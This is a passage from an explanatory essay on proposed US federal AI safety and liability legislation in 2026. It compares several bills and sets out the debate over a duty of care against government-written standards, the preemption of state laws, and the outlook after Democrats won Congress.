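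| Great American AI Act | A published plan that achieves "acceptable" mitigation | Includes risks to more than 50 people | Licensed auditors and government | Civil penalties and injunctions |
| AI LEAD Act | Reasonable care in design, among other grounds | Harm from any AI system | Injured people, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General | Liability for the harm |
| CLAIM Act | Easier claims by third parties | Harm caused by AI agents | Injured people | Damages |
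| September 30 push | Liability for misuse | Cyberattacks and other harms | Civil and criminal courts | Civil and criminal liability |

### Should the government write the standards?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and nineteen other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders on September 16, two days after the second Reuters report. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, and Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, signed as an individual. In the letter (ARI, 2026), they ask for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government instead of by AI companies. They also want compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states can exceed. The letter does not mention a duty of care or what is reasonable.

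Its main objection is that companies write their own rules. A duty of care does not quite allow this, because an official or a court can reject what a company thought was enough. But the company decides first, and the government then has to find out and object. With a standard written in advance, every developer would know what to do before it trained a model. The standard would also go out of date, like the law on ships' radios that did not cover the receivers the tugs needed.

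Congress could combine specific requirements with a general duty of reasonable care, as negligence law already does. NIST could require known precautions, such as checking whether cheap fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, and the general duty could cover dangers NIST had not anticipated. This would address most of the complaint in the letter.

Opponents of new rules say the government already has enough power. President Trump said on September 14 that existing authorities provide adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign a bill. Events in June partly support him, because they showed that the government can stop a model without a new law. His executive order of June 2 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, but less than two weeks later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models. The Center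 for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing regime. But export controls were not designed to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and developers cannot tell from them which tests to run. A statute with a standard and a right of appeal would limit officials' power as well as grant it, which may be one reason Anthropic wants a judge involved.

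Thune said Congress could put up guardrails "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". He promised too much, because a power to block releases is useful only if it sometimes delays one, and a delay does some harm. The better claim is that delays would be rare and worth the harm.

### What would happen to state law?

Some critics care less about the standard than about whether it replaces state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state law, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. The state laws are similar so far, since California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of catastrophic risk and nearly the same framework, but other states could write different ones.

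The coalition's signatories fear the opposite, that Congress will replace strong state laws with a weaker federal one. The risk is greatest for ordinary negligence claims. Suppose Congress created a duty of care that only the commerce secretary could enforce, and barred states from applying their own law to biological risks. If courts decided that this bar covered negligence lawsuits, the families in the earlier example could recover nothing, even though the company had been careless and a federal statute required it to be careful. A drafter could prevent this by adding a sentence that preserves such claims. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 includes a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. Its general savings clause may leave room for some state law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

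### Prospects in the new Congress

IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that people familiar with the Thune talks described the bill as the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the midterm elections. Congress did not pass it. Democrats then won both chambers and will take control in January 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, says they are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced systems and address companies' liability. Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee, which would make her framework a likely starting point.

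A duty of care may still be hard to pass. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a Senate bill on children's online safety would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing features that increase minors' engagement, but the House passed a version without that language. The new House may be more willing. In the Senate, though, most bills need 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats will therefore need Republican support, and Cruz has said that a federal standard must address the "patchwork of state laws". In exchange for a federal duty of care, Democrats may have to give up the state laws that developers already have to follow.
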